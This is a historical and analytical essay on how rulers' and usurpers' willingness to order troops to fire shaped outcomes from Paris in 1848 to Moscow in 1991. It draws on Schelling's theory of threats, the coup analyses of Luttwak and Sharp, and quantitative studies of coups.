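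The army attacked on the afternoon of 4 December. On the boulevards, where there was little or no fighting, soldiers fired for several minutes into crowds of onlookers and at the windows above them. Most estimates of the civilian dead are between 200 and 400, but republican exiles claimed far more. The army lost fewer than thirty men.

Historians disagree about whether the shooting on the boulevards was deliberate. The government claimed that snipers had fired from the houses. William Jesse, a British officer who watched from a balcony, wrote to *The Times* that he had seen nothing to provoke the shooting. Victor Hugo, who had helped to organise the resistance, thought the leaders of the coup had planned a massacre to terrify the city. But Hugo wrote as an exile who hated the president, and panic among the troops would explain the same facts. Even if the soldiers panicked, their commanders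 had sent them out to use overwhelming force and did not apologise for the result.

Paris was quiet the next day. In the provinces, especially in the south-east, tens of thousands took up arms for the republic, and the army defeated them town by town. The authorities arrested more than 26,000 people and transported nearly 10,000 to Algeria. Later that month the president held a referendum, under martial law in much of the country, and claimed about 7.4 million votes in favour and 640,000 against. A year later he made himself Emperor Napoleon III, and he ruled until Prussia defeated him in 1870.

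The Assembly had no usable force once its generals were in prison, so its scruples about violence made little difference. Louis-Napoléon, however, needed soldiers who would fire on Parisians, and his troops were willing to do so.

### Why Paris rose in 1848 and not in 1851

The volley of 1848 led Parisians to put up barricades. The shooting on the boulevards in 1851 killed several times as many people in the same part of Paris, but it led the insurgents to abandon their barricades.

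One explanation is that Louis-Napoléon kept using force and Louis-Philippe did not. In 1848 the volley came after a concession, so it looked like treachery to people who had been celebrating a few hours before. The crowd could then see from further concessions that it was winning, and anyone who joined the rising on the morning of 24 February could expect a hesitant enemy. In December 1851 the government had conceded nothing and showed no sign of stopping, so anyone who thought of joining could expect to be shot and the rising to fail.

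Another explanation is preparation. The police had removed the people who might have led a rising, and soldiers had occupied the government printing works. The new chief of staff of the National Guard had its drums broken so that nobody could call the Guard out. The president had also courted the army for years, treating soldiers at parades to champagne and garlic sausage. No similar preparations preceded the volley of 1848, which surprised the government as much as the crowd.

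A political explanation is that the middle-class militia and the workers both wanted Guizot gone in February 1848, whereas workers had little reason to defend the Assembly in 1851. In June 1848 General Louis-Eugène Cavaignac had put down a workers' rising for the previous assembly, killing some 3,000 insurgents and deporting thousands more. In 1850 the Assembly had taken the vote away from about three million men, and the president's posters promised to give it back. Workers in the Faubourg Saint-Antoine reportedly told Baudin that they would not get themselves killed to save his deputy's salary of 25 francs a day. Karl Marx wrote in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* that the propertied classes had come to see their own parliament as a source of disorder and preferred a strong ruler who would protect their business.

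The June rising helps to choose between these accounts. Cavaignac made no early-morning arrests, no one broke the drums, and he faced far more barricades than Louis-Napoléon did. He still won, after four days in which far more people were killed than on the Boulevard des Capucines. So preparation made the coup of 1851 easier, but a government could survive bloodshed in Paris without such preparation.

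Continuing to fire does not guarantee victory either. In July 1830 the troops of King Charles X fought in the streets of Paris for most of three days and killed hundreds of people. They lost the city after two infantry regiments changed sides, and the defeat put Louis-Philippe on the throne.

The political explanation fits all four episodes best. Much of the Parisian middle class opposed Charles X in 1830 and would not defend Louis-Philippe in February 1848. In June 1848 it feared the insurgents, and many of its members in the National Guard fought for the government. In December 1851 most of it stayed at home. The soldiers' obedience followed a similar pattern, perhaps because troops find it harder to fire when respectable people are on the other side. Louis-Napoléon's persistence may still have mattered. Many of the people his troops shot on the boulevards were well-dressed spectators,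 and their deaths might have turned their neighbours against him if he had wavered the next morning as Louis-Philippe did. But Louis-Philippe wavered largely because he had already lost his support, so it is hard to separate the effect of persistence from that of political support.

### Petrograd, February 1917

In February 1917 Russia was in its third winter of war and bread was short in Petrograd, the capital. Strikes began on 23 February by the Russian calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the western one, and within two days more than 200,000 workers had joined. Tsar Nicholas II was at army headquarters, hundreds of kilometres away. On the evening of the 25th he telegraphed General Sergei Khabalov, who commanded the city's military district, telling him to end the disorders the next day. Khabalov later testified that the telegram stunned him. He had been trying to avoid shooting, but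 he saw no other way to carry out the order.

He had about 3,500 police and a garrison of well over 150,000 soldiers. Most of the soldiers were in reserve battalions made up of new recruits, older men and convalescents. They lived in overcrowded barracks and dreaded being sent to the front.

On Sunday 26 February several units obeyed the order to fire. The training detachment of the Volynsky regiment killed about forty people around Znamenskaya Square. A company of the Pavlovsky regiment mutinied when it heard that its comrades were shooting civilians, but loyal troops disarmed it. The garrison as a whole had seemed reliable that day. By evening the centre of the city was quiet, and the government felt safe enough to suspend the Duma, the parliament.

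That night Timofey Kirpichnikov, a sergeant in the Volynsky detachment, agreed with other sergeants that they would not shoot again. He was a wounded veteran known for strictness, which made him an unlikely mutineer but also helped him persuade others. In the morning the men refused to go out, and someone shot their commander dead as he left. They now faced execution if the mutiny failed, which gave them a strong reason to spread it. They went from barracks to barracks to bring out other regiments. By nightfall tens of thousands of soldiers had joined, and Khabalov could find at most a couple of thousand who would obey him.

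The tsar still had millions of men at the front. He sent General Nikolai Ivanov towards the capital with a small force, but the high command halted the expedition, partly because politicians in Petrograd assured it that they were restoring order. On 2 March the chief of staff asked the front commanders whether Nicholas should abdicate. They advised him to, and Nicholas abdicated that day. Casualties in Petrograd are commonly put at 1,443, which some writers take to be the dead and others the dead and wounded.

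Historians have long disagreed about who led the revolution. Leon Trotsky's *History of the Russian Revolution* credited workers whom Lenin's party had trained, while others think the strikes and the mutiny had no central direction. A separate argument is that the tsar lost his capital to the mutiny but kept his throne until his commanders decided not to retake the city for him. They wanted to keep the army in the war against Germany, and a battle for Petrograd would have interfered with that.

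Nicholas gave the order to fire and his troops obeyed it, but he fell within a week. Tired and disaffected soldiers explain his fall better than any lack of will at the top. Twelve years earlier, on Bloody Sunday in January 1905, troops in the same city had fired on workers carrying a petition to the tsar, killing at least 130 people and probably more. Strikes and revolts followed across the empire, and in October Nicholas had to promise an elected parliament. But most of the army kept obeying him, the war with Japan ended that summer, and in December guardsmen from the capital crushed an armed rising in Moscow.

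The main change by 1917 was in the soldiers' own situation. In his account of the night in barracks, Kirpichnikov dwells on the sisters and mothers in the bread queues, and there is no reason to think he made that up. The men also hated the war and feared the trenches, and siding with the crowd was one way to escape both. Whatever their mix of motives, they could stand in the streets without choosing a side as long as Khabalov avoided bloodshed, but his order to shoot, carried out on Sunday, forced them to choose.

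### Rome, October 1922

By the autumn of 1922 Benito Mussolini's Fascists had a private army, the Blackshirts, which had spent two years beating and killing socialists across northern and central Italy. In late October he threatened to march on Rome unless he got a share of power. On the night of the 27th his men began to seize railway stations, telegraph offices and prefectures, and columns gathered outside the capital.

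Estimates of the number of Fascist marchers go up to about 30,000. Many had only clubs or old rifles, it was raining hard, and the army stopped some of their trains by cutting the railway lines. General Emanuele Pugliese, who commanded the Rome garrison, had about 28,000 soldiers with artillery and armoured cars. Mussolini stayed in Milan.

During the night the prime minister, Luigi Facta, and his cabinet decided, with the support of interior minister Paolino Taddei, to declare a state of siege, which would have put the army in charge. The government sent the order to the provinces early on 28 October, before King Victor Emmanuel III had signed the decree. When Facta brought it to him that morning, the king refused to sign. The government had to cancel the order, and Facta resigned. Over the next day conservatives tried to form a cabinet that included Fascist ministers, but Mussolini insisted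 on becoming prime minister. On the 29th the king invited him to form a government. Mussolini arrived in Rome by sleeping car the next morning, and his followers paraded through the city on the 31st. Few people died in the march itself, although there were fatal clashes in several other cities and in Rome's working-class San Lorenzo district.

The main dispute is over the king's reasons. He later claimed that he had wanted to avoid bloodshed and had heard that the Fascist force was several times larger than it was. By one well-known story, a senior general told him that the army would do its duty but that it would be better not to test it. He may also have feared that the Fascists would replace him with his cousin, the Duke of Aosta, whom they liked. Several retired generals were marching with the Blackshirts. Many of the politicians, landowners and industrialists around the king did not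 want the Fascists crushed, because they expected Mussolini to deal with the socialists and then settle down as an ordinary minister.

Recent experience did not support the fear that troops would disobey, which is the most respectable of these motives. At Christmas 1920 the government sent the army and navy to expel the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio from Fiume, an Adriatic port he had seized with nationalist volunteers. Many officers admired D'Annunzio, who was a war hero, but the troops attacked, about fifty people died, and he gave in. At Sarzana in July 1921 a handful of military policemen fired on some 500 Blackshirts, who fled. During the march, troops and police at Cremona shot several Fascists who were trying to take over public buildings, though in other towns officials and officers let the squads in without a fight. Some men in the provinces would probably have evaded a firm order, but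 enough in Rome would probably have obeyed it.

The defender had usable force and never tried it, so Rome is the clearest of the six cases in which a seizure of power succeeded because nobody gave the order to fire. But it is poor evidence that conscience prevents such orders, because the Italian state had shown little hesitation about shooting strikers. In 1898 a general used cannon against crowds in Milan, killing at least eighty people, and the king's father decorated him for it. An anarchist murdered the father in 1900 to avenge them, which may have given the king his own reasons to be cautious. The men who advised restraint in 1922 were partly sympathetic to Mussolini and partly hoping to use him. If a socialist militia had camped outside Rome, much the same people would very likely have wanted the army to fire.

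### Munich, November 1923

Adolf Hitler was one of many German nationalists who wanted to copy Mussolini with a march on Berlin. Bavaria looked like a good place to start. Three right-wing men ran it under emergency powers: Gustav von Kahr, the state commissioner, Otto von Lossow, the army commander, and Hans von Seisser, the head of the state police. They despised the republican government in Berlin and had discussed moving against it.

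On the evening of 8 November 1923 Hitler burst into a Munich beer hall where Kahr was speaking, fired a pistol at the ceiling, and forced the three men at gunpoint to promise their support. After Hitler left the hall, his ally Erich Ludendorff, a celebrated First World War general, let them go on their word of honour. During the night they renounced the promise and called in loyal troops.

By the next morning the putsch was failing, and Ludendorff proposed a march into the city centre. He and Hitler counted on soldiers and policemen not to shoot at him. About 2,000 men set out and pushed through a police line at the river. Near the Feldherrnhalle, a monument on the Odeonsplatz, they met about 130 state policemen under a lieutenant, Michael von Godin. Someone fired a shot, and the shooting that followed lasted a minute at most. The marchers fled. That day fifteen putschists, four policemen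 and a bystander died. Hitler escaped with a dislocated shoulder, and police arrested him two days later.

Each side said that the other had fired first. Godin reported that a marcher aimed a pistol at him but hit a policeman, Nikolaus Hollweg, and that the company opened fire before he could give the order. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the men who fired the two volleys with the most famous consequences, in Paris in 1848 and in Munich, both did so without an immediate order. The outcomes differed because Louis-Philippe's government was already giving way, whereas the army and police in Munich had spent the night preparing to end the putsch.

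Sympathy alone cannot explain why Munich differed from Rome, because Kahr, Lossow and Seisser shared many of Hitler's aims. But they had troops at their disposal, and Hitler gave them strong reasons to use those troops against him. He had held them up with a pistol, humiliated them in public and planned to make them his subordinates. They also knew that the army command in Berlin would act against them if they joined him. Mussolini, by contrast, had asked the king for office and left him on his throne.

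Another German putsch shows that a defender could sometimes win without firing. In March 1920 mutinous troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Most army commanders would not fight fellow soldiers, and the government fled. But workers went on a general strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and he gave up within five days. The police in Munich stopped a putsch much faster, in a minute, but neither they nor the Berlin strikers had to face the whole army.

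The shooting kept Hitler from power only temporarily. A sympathetic court sentenced him to five years in prison for treason, the minimum the law allowed, and he was released before the end of 1924. Having concluded that he could not take the state by fighting its army and police, he sought office through elections. In January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, which gave his government command of men like those who had fired on the Odeonsplatz.

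## Soldiers, crowds and the theory of threats, 1960 to 1991

When Hitler and Ludendorff marched into the centre of Munich in 1923, they bet that the police would give way rather than shoot. The American economist Thomas Schelling later developed a general theory of such bets. He wrote mainly about bargaining and nuclear war, but his reasoning also applies to a general outside a palace or a crowd in front of a tank.

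### Threats and the power to bind oneself

A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling mentions a driver who threatens to bump any car that does not give way. The driver does not want a collision, so the other motorist has reason to ignore the threat. To be believed, the driver needs a commitment, something that makes backing down impossible or worse for him than a collision.

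Schelling's main example is a house sale in which the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses, but each would rather swerve than crash. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in each of which only one driver swerves. The winner is whoever first convinces the other that he will not swerve. According to Schelling, a driver can do this by speeding up until he can no longer stop, which leaves the other with what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. This fails if the other driver does not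 notice, and it kills them both if they try it at the same moment.

Some people don't need such a device. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling retells a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who makes explosives for anarchists walks around London with a bomb in his jacket and his hand on the detonator, and the police leave him alone. He explains that their belief "in my will to use the means" protects him, and that the bomb alone would not.

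Someone with a reputation for ruthlessness can therefore win without killing anyone. Schelling thought Hitler had this advantage, and that the American government could not copy it because it had to look responsible. A scrupulous ruler who threatens to massacre a crowd has the same difficulty. Schelling suggested that a crowd may not believe tanks on riot duty will fire their machine guns, because the harm would be too great, and that a bumper giving a mild electric shock was a more believable threat.

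Unarmed people can make commitments too. Gandhi's followers stopped trains by lying on the tracks. Once a train was too close for them to get away, only the driver could prevent their deaths. This method works only if the driver is unwilling to kill them.

### A simple model of a clash

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how reluctant to fight a defender must be for a weak usurper to succeed. Suppose both sides value power at V and the usurper would win a fight with probability p. Each side has an aversion to fighting, measured in the same units as V, that covers its losses, the punishment it risks and its horror at killing. A side that yields gains and loses nothing. The defender fights only if (1 − p)V exceeds its aversion, and the usurper fights only if pV exceeds its own.

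If V is 100 and p is 0.2, the defender will fight when its cost of fighting is below 80, and the usurper will fight when its cost is below 20. This gives four possibilities.

| | Usurper's cost below 20 | Usurper's cost above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender's cost below 80** | They fight, and the usurper wins one time in five | The usurper backs down |
| **Defender's cost above 80** | The defender yields and the usurper wins unopposed | Neither wants to fight, as in chicken |

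This usurper can be sure of winning unopposed only if its cost is below 20 and the defender's is above 80, a gap of more than 60. In general, the gap must exceed (1 − 2p)V, which is 20 when p is 0.4 and 80 when p is 0.1, so a weaker usurper needs a larger gap. A usurper with at least an even chance of winning doesn't need to be the more willing side.

Ruthlessness removes a defender's horror of killing but not its expected losses. Suppose a defender puts its expected losses at 35 and its horror of killing at 50. Together they come to 85, so it yields. A ruthless defender with the same army would count only the 35 and would fight. But if an order to fire would make several regiments change sides and raise the usurper's chances from 0.2 to 0.7, fighting would be worth only 30, and the ruthless defender would yield too.

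The model also assumes that each side knows how much the other would mind a fight. At Munich, Ludendorff overestimated how much the police would mind shooting at a war hero.

### Luttwak's plotters and Sharp's subjects

Two other writers were more concerned with how killing affects p. The military strategist Edward Luttwak wrote *Coup d'État* (1968) as a handbook for plotters. His plotters control a small part of the state and use it to capture the rest before anyone can react. Time's review of the book, *How to Seize a Country*, said the average coup lasts about 13 hours from its launch, and described the whole art as working out which forces could stop the coup and neutralising them beforehand.

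*Coup d'État* advises plotters to start by arresting the few people who could deploy force against them and any especially popular leader. Other arrests can follow once the soldiers and officials who are waiting to see who wins have joined the coup. The book also advises seizing the main broadcasting station and disabling the others, possibly with the help of just one cooperative technician.

Bloodshed hinders a coup because it gives undecided units a reason to fight and loses the plotters the cooperation of the army and ministries they hope to run the next day. According to Sizzltek wiki's summary of *Coup d'État*, Luttwak wanted plotters to infiltrate guarded headquarters rather than shed much blood to take them. This restraint is purely tactical, so a ruthless plotter could easily follow the advice.

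Luttwak warns that a captured minister who is used to being obeyed may talk the young soldiers guarding him into changing sides. A plotter might conclude that it is safer to kill him. Luttwak instead recommends sending large, carefully chosen arrest teams.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, looked at the problem from the perspective of the people whom plotters and dictators want to rule. The Albert Einstein Institution's *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* abridges his main book, *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp argued, much as Hume had, that rulers have no power of their own. They need officials, skilled workers, money, soldiers and a general belief in their right to command, all of which depend on obedience. Punishment cannot replace obedience, because shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch does not get the ditch dug.

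Sharp used the term "political jiu-jitsu" for repression that backfires on a ruler. When troops attack people who stay disciplined and do not hit back, bystanders may join the resistance and the ruler's own supporters may abandon him. This can happen even if the ruler has no conscience. Sharp listed four ways nonviolent action can succeed, and considered conversion of the opponent the rarest. In the other three, the opponent makes concessions, can no longer govern, or sees his regime fall apart.

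But shooting some of the ditch-diggers may persuade the others to dig. Sharp concedes in his abridged text that fear of punishment produces obedience and that most people will not accept the consequences of refusing. Schelling wrote in an introduction to Sharp's book that violence cannot directly make anyone perform a task and "can only make it hurt if they don't". That may be enough for a ruler if the killing frightens more people than it angers. Scholars have since tested Sharp's claim statistically.

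### Algiers, April 1961

By April 1961 France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than six years, and President Charles de Gaulle was preparing to accept Algerian independence. On the night of 21 April, units led by four generals who wanted to keep Algeria French seized Algiers. To succeed, they also had to bring down the government in Paris.

De Gaulle broadcast an order on 23 April forbidding soldiers to obey the rebels and authorising "all means" to stop them. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios. His prime minister, Michel Debré, feared an airborne landing and asked civilians to go to the airports and reason with the paratroopers. The next day ten million workers joined a one-hour strike.

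*The Anti-Coup*, by Sharp and Jenkins, describes how the army in Algeria undermined the revolt from within. Pilots flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of the country, and others faked mechanical trouble. Soldiers stayed in their barracks, and clerks lost files. On 25 April de Gaulle ordered loyal troops to fire on the rebels, but by then it was unnecessary. The generals gave up that night, and the paratroopers left the city. Three people had probably died in the revolt.

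*Coup d'État* attributes the failure chiefly to the mobilisation of French public opinion, which depended on radio, television, union branches and transport that the plotters had not disabled. Luttwak and Sharp broadly agree about Algiers, although Luttwak was advising plotters and Sharp their opponents. A one-hour strike could not have hurt the generals much in itself, but Zunes (2017), in *Civil Resistance Against Coups*, argues that civilian resistance showed undecided people that a takeover would not go smoothly. This is close to Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers in a coup try above all to end up on the same side as other soldiers.

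The government was also more willing to shoot than the rebels were. The generals' leader, Maurice Challe, did not want French soldiers to kill one another and refused to arm the militant settlers. The sergeants in Algeria were so devoted to him that after his surrender the government sent riot police instead of soldiers to escort him to France. His restraint may have lost him some wavering garrisons, but firing on them would not have brought back the planes or won over the conscripts. In the model, Challe had both a low p and a high cost, and de Gaulle gave him no reason to think that the government would yield.

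Zunes points out that Sharp and Jenkins rely on three cases in which resistance worked (the Kapp putsch, Algiers, and Moscow in 1991) and do not compare them with failures. All three were also attempts to install a new ruler. A harder test of Sharp's theory is an established government that turns its army on its own people.

### Iran, 1978 to 1979

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi of Iran had about 400,000 soldiers and the support of the United States. From January 1978 his troops fired repeatedly on protesters, many of whom followed the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini. The funerals, and the mourning ceremonies held forty days after each set of deaths, brought out new crowds.

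Early on 8 September the government announced martial law in Tehran. Thousands of people had gathered in Jaleh Square, many of them apparently unaware of the ban on gatherings, and soldiers shot into the crowd. The opposition claimed that thousands had died on what became known as Black Friday, while the government admitted to fewer than a hundred deaths. After the revolution Emadeddin Baghi, who had access to the records of the new state's foundation for martyrs' families, counted 64 dead in the square and 24 elsewhere in the capital. His figure is somewhat credible because the foundation had a strong incentive to find more victims.

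Most Iranians believed the higher figures at the time, so the Shah suffered the backlash of an enormous massacre after a much smaller one. The killings cleared the streets of Tehran for a while, but within days strikes were spreading through the oil industry, and that autumn they cut off most of the country's exports. Soldiers could occupy the oilfields but could not easily run them, as one would expect from Sharp's ditch-digging example.

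Historians and former officials still argue over whether the Shah fell because he would not kill enough people or because his army could no longer do it for him. Some evidence suggests he was reluctant. Generals urged a harsher crackdown, but he restrained the military government he appointed in November and said on the radio that he had heard the voice of the revolution. In the memoir he wrote in exile, he claimed that a dictator can save himself by shedding his countrymen's blood but a king may not. That claim is flattering to him, and he had run a feared secret police. He was also secretly ill with cancer and received conflicting advice from Washington, so conscience was at most one of several reasons for his hesitation.

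The sociologist Charles Kurzman argues that the Shah's army was weak. The Shah had not given up force, as his troops went on killing demonstrators throughout the autumn and winter. But his commanders worried about what would happen to conscripts who faced crowds from their own neighbourhoods day after day. In December more than a million people marched in Tehran over two days. During the marches, soldiers at a barracks of the Imperial Guard, the Shah's elite force, shot several of their officers, and desertions rose. The Shah had also made his generals report to him separately so that they could not plot together, and they found it hard to act without him.

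In June 1963, also under the Shah, troops shot at crowds protesting against Khomeini's arrest and ended the riots within days. The prime minister, Asadollah Alam, said he pressed for firmness while the Shah wavered. But the crowds of 1963 were much smaller, and no general strike followed.

A more ruthless Shah might have kept power by striking hard early in the autumn of 1978, while the garrisons were obedient and the strikes were only beginning. By January this was much less likely to work. He left the country on 16 January 1979, and the monarchy fell less than a month later. On 9 February air force technicians mutinied in Tehran, and the Imperial Guard failed to put them down. Crowds took weapons from the armouries, and on 11 February the generals declared the army neutral. The Shah's scruples cannot explain that final defeat, because he was already abroad.

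### Beijing and Leipzig, 1989

The students who occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing in the spring of 1989 wanted talks with the government and a freer press. They were not trying to take power, but Deng Xiaoping and the other party elders who made China's final decisions treated them as a threat to Communist rule. The party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using the army and lost his post.

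The leaders declared martial law on 20 May, and the first attempt to enforce it failed. Residents stood in front of the army's trucks, gave the soldiers food and argued with them. The troops did not have permission to shoot their way through, and they withdrew after a few days. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city, and a military court later sent him to prison.

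On the night of 3 June the army came back with orders to clear the square by any means necessary. Soldiers fired into the crowds blocking the main roads, and killed most of their victims there rather than in the square. Xu's 38th Army, under other officers, did much of the shooting. The government put the death toll, including soldiers, at roughly 300. Outside estimates range from several hundred to well over 2,000.

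The same tactic had worked in May and failed in June. Soldiers whose truck was blocked had what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid bloodshed, and in May their orders required them to take it. On 5 June a man with shopping bags stood in the path of a column of tanks and stopped it, and the leading driver tried to steer round him. The driver's reluctance saved the man but did not change who controlled the city. The army had other units and replacement officers, so an individual refusal could not stop it. Protests and strikes broke out in other cities, and the party suppressed them.

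Beijing is a hard case for Sharp, because the protesters kept good discipline for seven weeks and still failed. By most accounts, the army had already begun shooting when some residents beat soldiers to death and burned vehicles on the night of the massacre, so this breach of discipline probably doesn't explain the failure. The better explanation within Sharp's own theory is that the government did not need the protesters' cooperation. Peasants made up most of the population and kept farming, officials kept working, and the army obeyed.

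Four months later the Communist government of East Germany, which had publicly approved of what the Chinese government did, faced a similar decision in Leipzig. Demonstrators met there every Monday after prayers in the Nikolaikirche, a Protestant church. A local newspaper printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. On 9 October several thousand police, soldiers and armed factory militiamen were waiting in the city, and rumours spread that hospitals had stocked extra blood.

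About 70,000 people came, far more than the authorities had expected. The conductor Kurt Masur, three local party secretaries and two other citizens made a broadcast appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a senior member of the national leadership, promised to call him back. Hackenberg and the police chief could not wait, so they told their forces to stay on the defensive. By the time Krenz rang to approve, the march had gone round the city centre. Krenz later took credit for the peaceful outcome, though the men in Leipzig deserved more of it. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, lost power nine days after the march, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

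The Leipzig officials had forces they could use, though some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Nobody gave the order to fire, and it is hard to tell how much of that was conscience and how much was calculation. Their forces were badly outnumbered, and the officials might have been blamed for a massacre that Berlin had never clearly ordered. The highest leaders in Beijing had publicly committed themselves and kept control of the decision, whereas East Germany's hesitant leadership left it to men who lived in Leipzig.

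East Germany had also lost Soviet protection. In June 1953 Soviet troops had used tanks to crush a workers' uprising there, killing dozens of people. In 1989 hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers were still in the country, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept them in barracks. Even a defender of the regime in Leipzig who felt no horror at killing would have had a much smaller chance of winning than his predecessors had in 1953.

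Events in Romania suggest what might have followed a massacre. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu's forces shot demonstrators in Timișoara and then in Bucharest. The army changed sides within a week of the first shootings, and soldiers executed Ceaușescu on 25 December. He and Deng were both prepared to have crowds shot, but only Deng's army stayed loyal.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev while he was on holiday in Crimea, to stop him from transferring power to the Soviet republics. The group included his vice-president, prime minister, defence and interior ministers, and the head of the KGB, the security service. Few usurpers have controlled so much force at the start, and on paper their p was close to 1.

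The plotters made the mistakes that Luttwak's handbook warns against. They let Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, reach the republic's parliament building, where he climbed onto a tank and denounced them. Once he was inside with thousands of people around the building, they could no longer remove him quietly. Louis-Napoléon had avoided this problem in 1851 by arresting his main opponents in their beds. Sharp and Jenkins add that opposition journalists secretly printed a joint newspaper, a banned radio station kept broadcasting, and state television showed Yeltsin's speech. The KGB censor on duty chose not to block it.

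Citizens gave the soldiers food and pleaded with them to change sides, and ten tank crews turned their turrets away from the building to defend it. On the second day the plotters prepared an assault in which paratroopers and interior ministry forces would clear a way through the crowd for Alpha, an elite KGB unit. The commanders of the paratroops and the air force refused to take part, and a few hours before the planned attack Alpha's commander announced that his men would not go against the people. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles in an underpass. The next morning the army began to leave Moscow, and the coup was over. Sharp and Jenkins put the death toll at five.

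Zunes credits the crowd with deterring the assault, but he notes that the protests were fairly small for such a large country and that most workers ignored Yeltsin's call for a general strike. The case only partly supports Sharp's idea that a society can stop a usurper by refusing to cooperate, because most of the country never had time to refuse. Instead, the crowd raised the number of people soldiers would have to kill, at a time when the soldiers did not know who would be in charge the following week.

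Sharp and Jenkins themselves warn against relying on human barricades, because plotters can take a building "if they are willing to kill enough people". Alpha could almost certainly have taken the White House. The plotters also seem to have been unwilling to carry out a massacre, and after their arrest they denied ever giving a final order to attack. Several officers later claimed to have refused such an order, though they had reason to say so once Yeltsin had won.

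In January 1991 Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, in an operation that killed about fourteen people. Gorbachev then denied having ordered it, and Alpha's soldiers felt that Moscow had abandoned them. In August, whatever they felt about shooting Russians, they had good reason to fear that politicians would again leave them to take the blame.

Pavel Grachev, the paratroop commander who refused in 1991, faced much the same decision two years later. In October 1993 Yeltsin held the Kremlin. He had illegally dissolved parliament, and his opponents there were holding out in the White House. Some of their supporters had already attacked the city hall and the television centre. Grachev, now defence minister, hesitated and asked Yeltsin for a written order. When he had it, his tanks shelled the White House. Official figures put the dead from the two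 weeks of conflict at just under 150, and Yeltsin kept power for another six years.

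## What the statistics say about violence and success

Pavel Grachev refused to attack the Russian parliament in 1991 and shelled it in 1993, and both times the side he helped won. Two cases are too few to show how often killing helps a side win, so political scientists have compared hundreds of coups, protest campaigns and bombed villages. The main weakness of these comparisons is that people who kill are usually in a different position from people who do not.

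### Why bloody coups look like failures

Bloody coups can succeed less often than bloodless ones even if willingness to kill helps plotters win. Suppose there are 100 coups (the numbers are invented). In 60 of them nobody resists, the plotters kill no one, and 90 per cent succeed. In the other 40 the defenders resist, the plotters kill people, and 40 per cent succeed. Bloodshed then appears to more than halve a coup's chances. But if plotters who met resistance and would not kill would have won only 10 per cent of the time, willingness to kill raised the success rate of the resisted coups from 10 to 40 per cent.

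| | Coups | Successes | Successes if the plotters had not killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No resistance, bloodless** | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| **Resistance, bloody** | 40 | 16 | 4 |
| **Total** | 100 | 70 | 58 |

In this example, the plotters succeed in 12 more coups by killing than they would have without it, even though bloody coups fail far more often than bloodless ones. Researchers call this a selection problem. Coups turn bloody when they meet resistance, which also makes them more likely to fail, so the bloody coups are the harder cases.

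Killing could also have made the coups less likely to succeed. If the 40 resisted coups would have succeeded 60 per cent of the time without killing, then killing prevented 8 victories. The historical record would look the same in either case, because it contains only what happened. Researchers can compare coups that are similar in the plotters' rank or the country's wealth, but no dataset records whether a colonel knew that the palace guard would fight. The most helpful evidence comes from cases where violence struck some places and not others more or less by chance.

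### Which coups turn bloody

De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, gathered data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Someone died in just under half of them. Coups against military rulers were less violent than coups against civilian dictators. De Bruin argues that military rulers can better judge whether the plotters will win and worry more about the damage a fight would do. They also tend to fare better after losing power, she argues, so they have less reason to do whatever it takes to keep it.

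If she is right, rulers who can see that they are beaten give up without a fight, so the bloodless coups include many that the plotters had already won. The real data would then have the same selection problem as the invented example.

Rank has a similar effect. De Bruin found less bloodshed in coups led by senior officers than in those led by junior officers and enlisted men, and senior officers also succeed more often, according to other research. A general may not need to shoot anyone because he can call other generals for support, and a sergeant would not gain those contacts by choosing not to shoot.

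Many rulers set up a presidential guard or militia as a counterweight to the army to protect themselves. Coups against these rulers were no bloodier than others. But according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin's later book finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup more likely to escalate into civil war. Both findings can be true if counterweights seldom affect whether anyone dies but occasionally turn a short clash into a long one.

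Luttwak's tactical reason for avoiding bloodshed applies only during the coup. De Bruin, in *Coups, protests, and violence*, explains that even officers who favour a coup fear that fighting would damage the army's cohesion. Once senior officers have accepted the new government, that fear fades, because the government's remaining opponents are mostly civilians. Plotters who kill no one on the first day may therefore shoot demonstrators a week later, even if their willingness to kill hasn't changed.

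### Joining the side that will win

For *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing coup participants. Most of his case studies come from Ghana. Most of the officers he interviewed said their political opinions had mattered little. They wanted to be on the winning side, and they did not want to get their men killed for a lost cause. Singh rejects both the idea that a coup is a small battle, which he associates with Luttwak, and the idea that it is a kind of election among officers.

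A coup is a coordination problem because each officer's best choice depends on what the others will do. An officer may dislike the plotters and still join them because he thinks his colleagues will. Plotters who have captured the radio station therefore have reason to announce that they have already won, since this may become true if enough officers believe it. On this account, coups kill few people because soldiers stop resisting once they can guess who will win.

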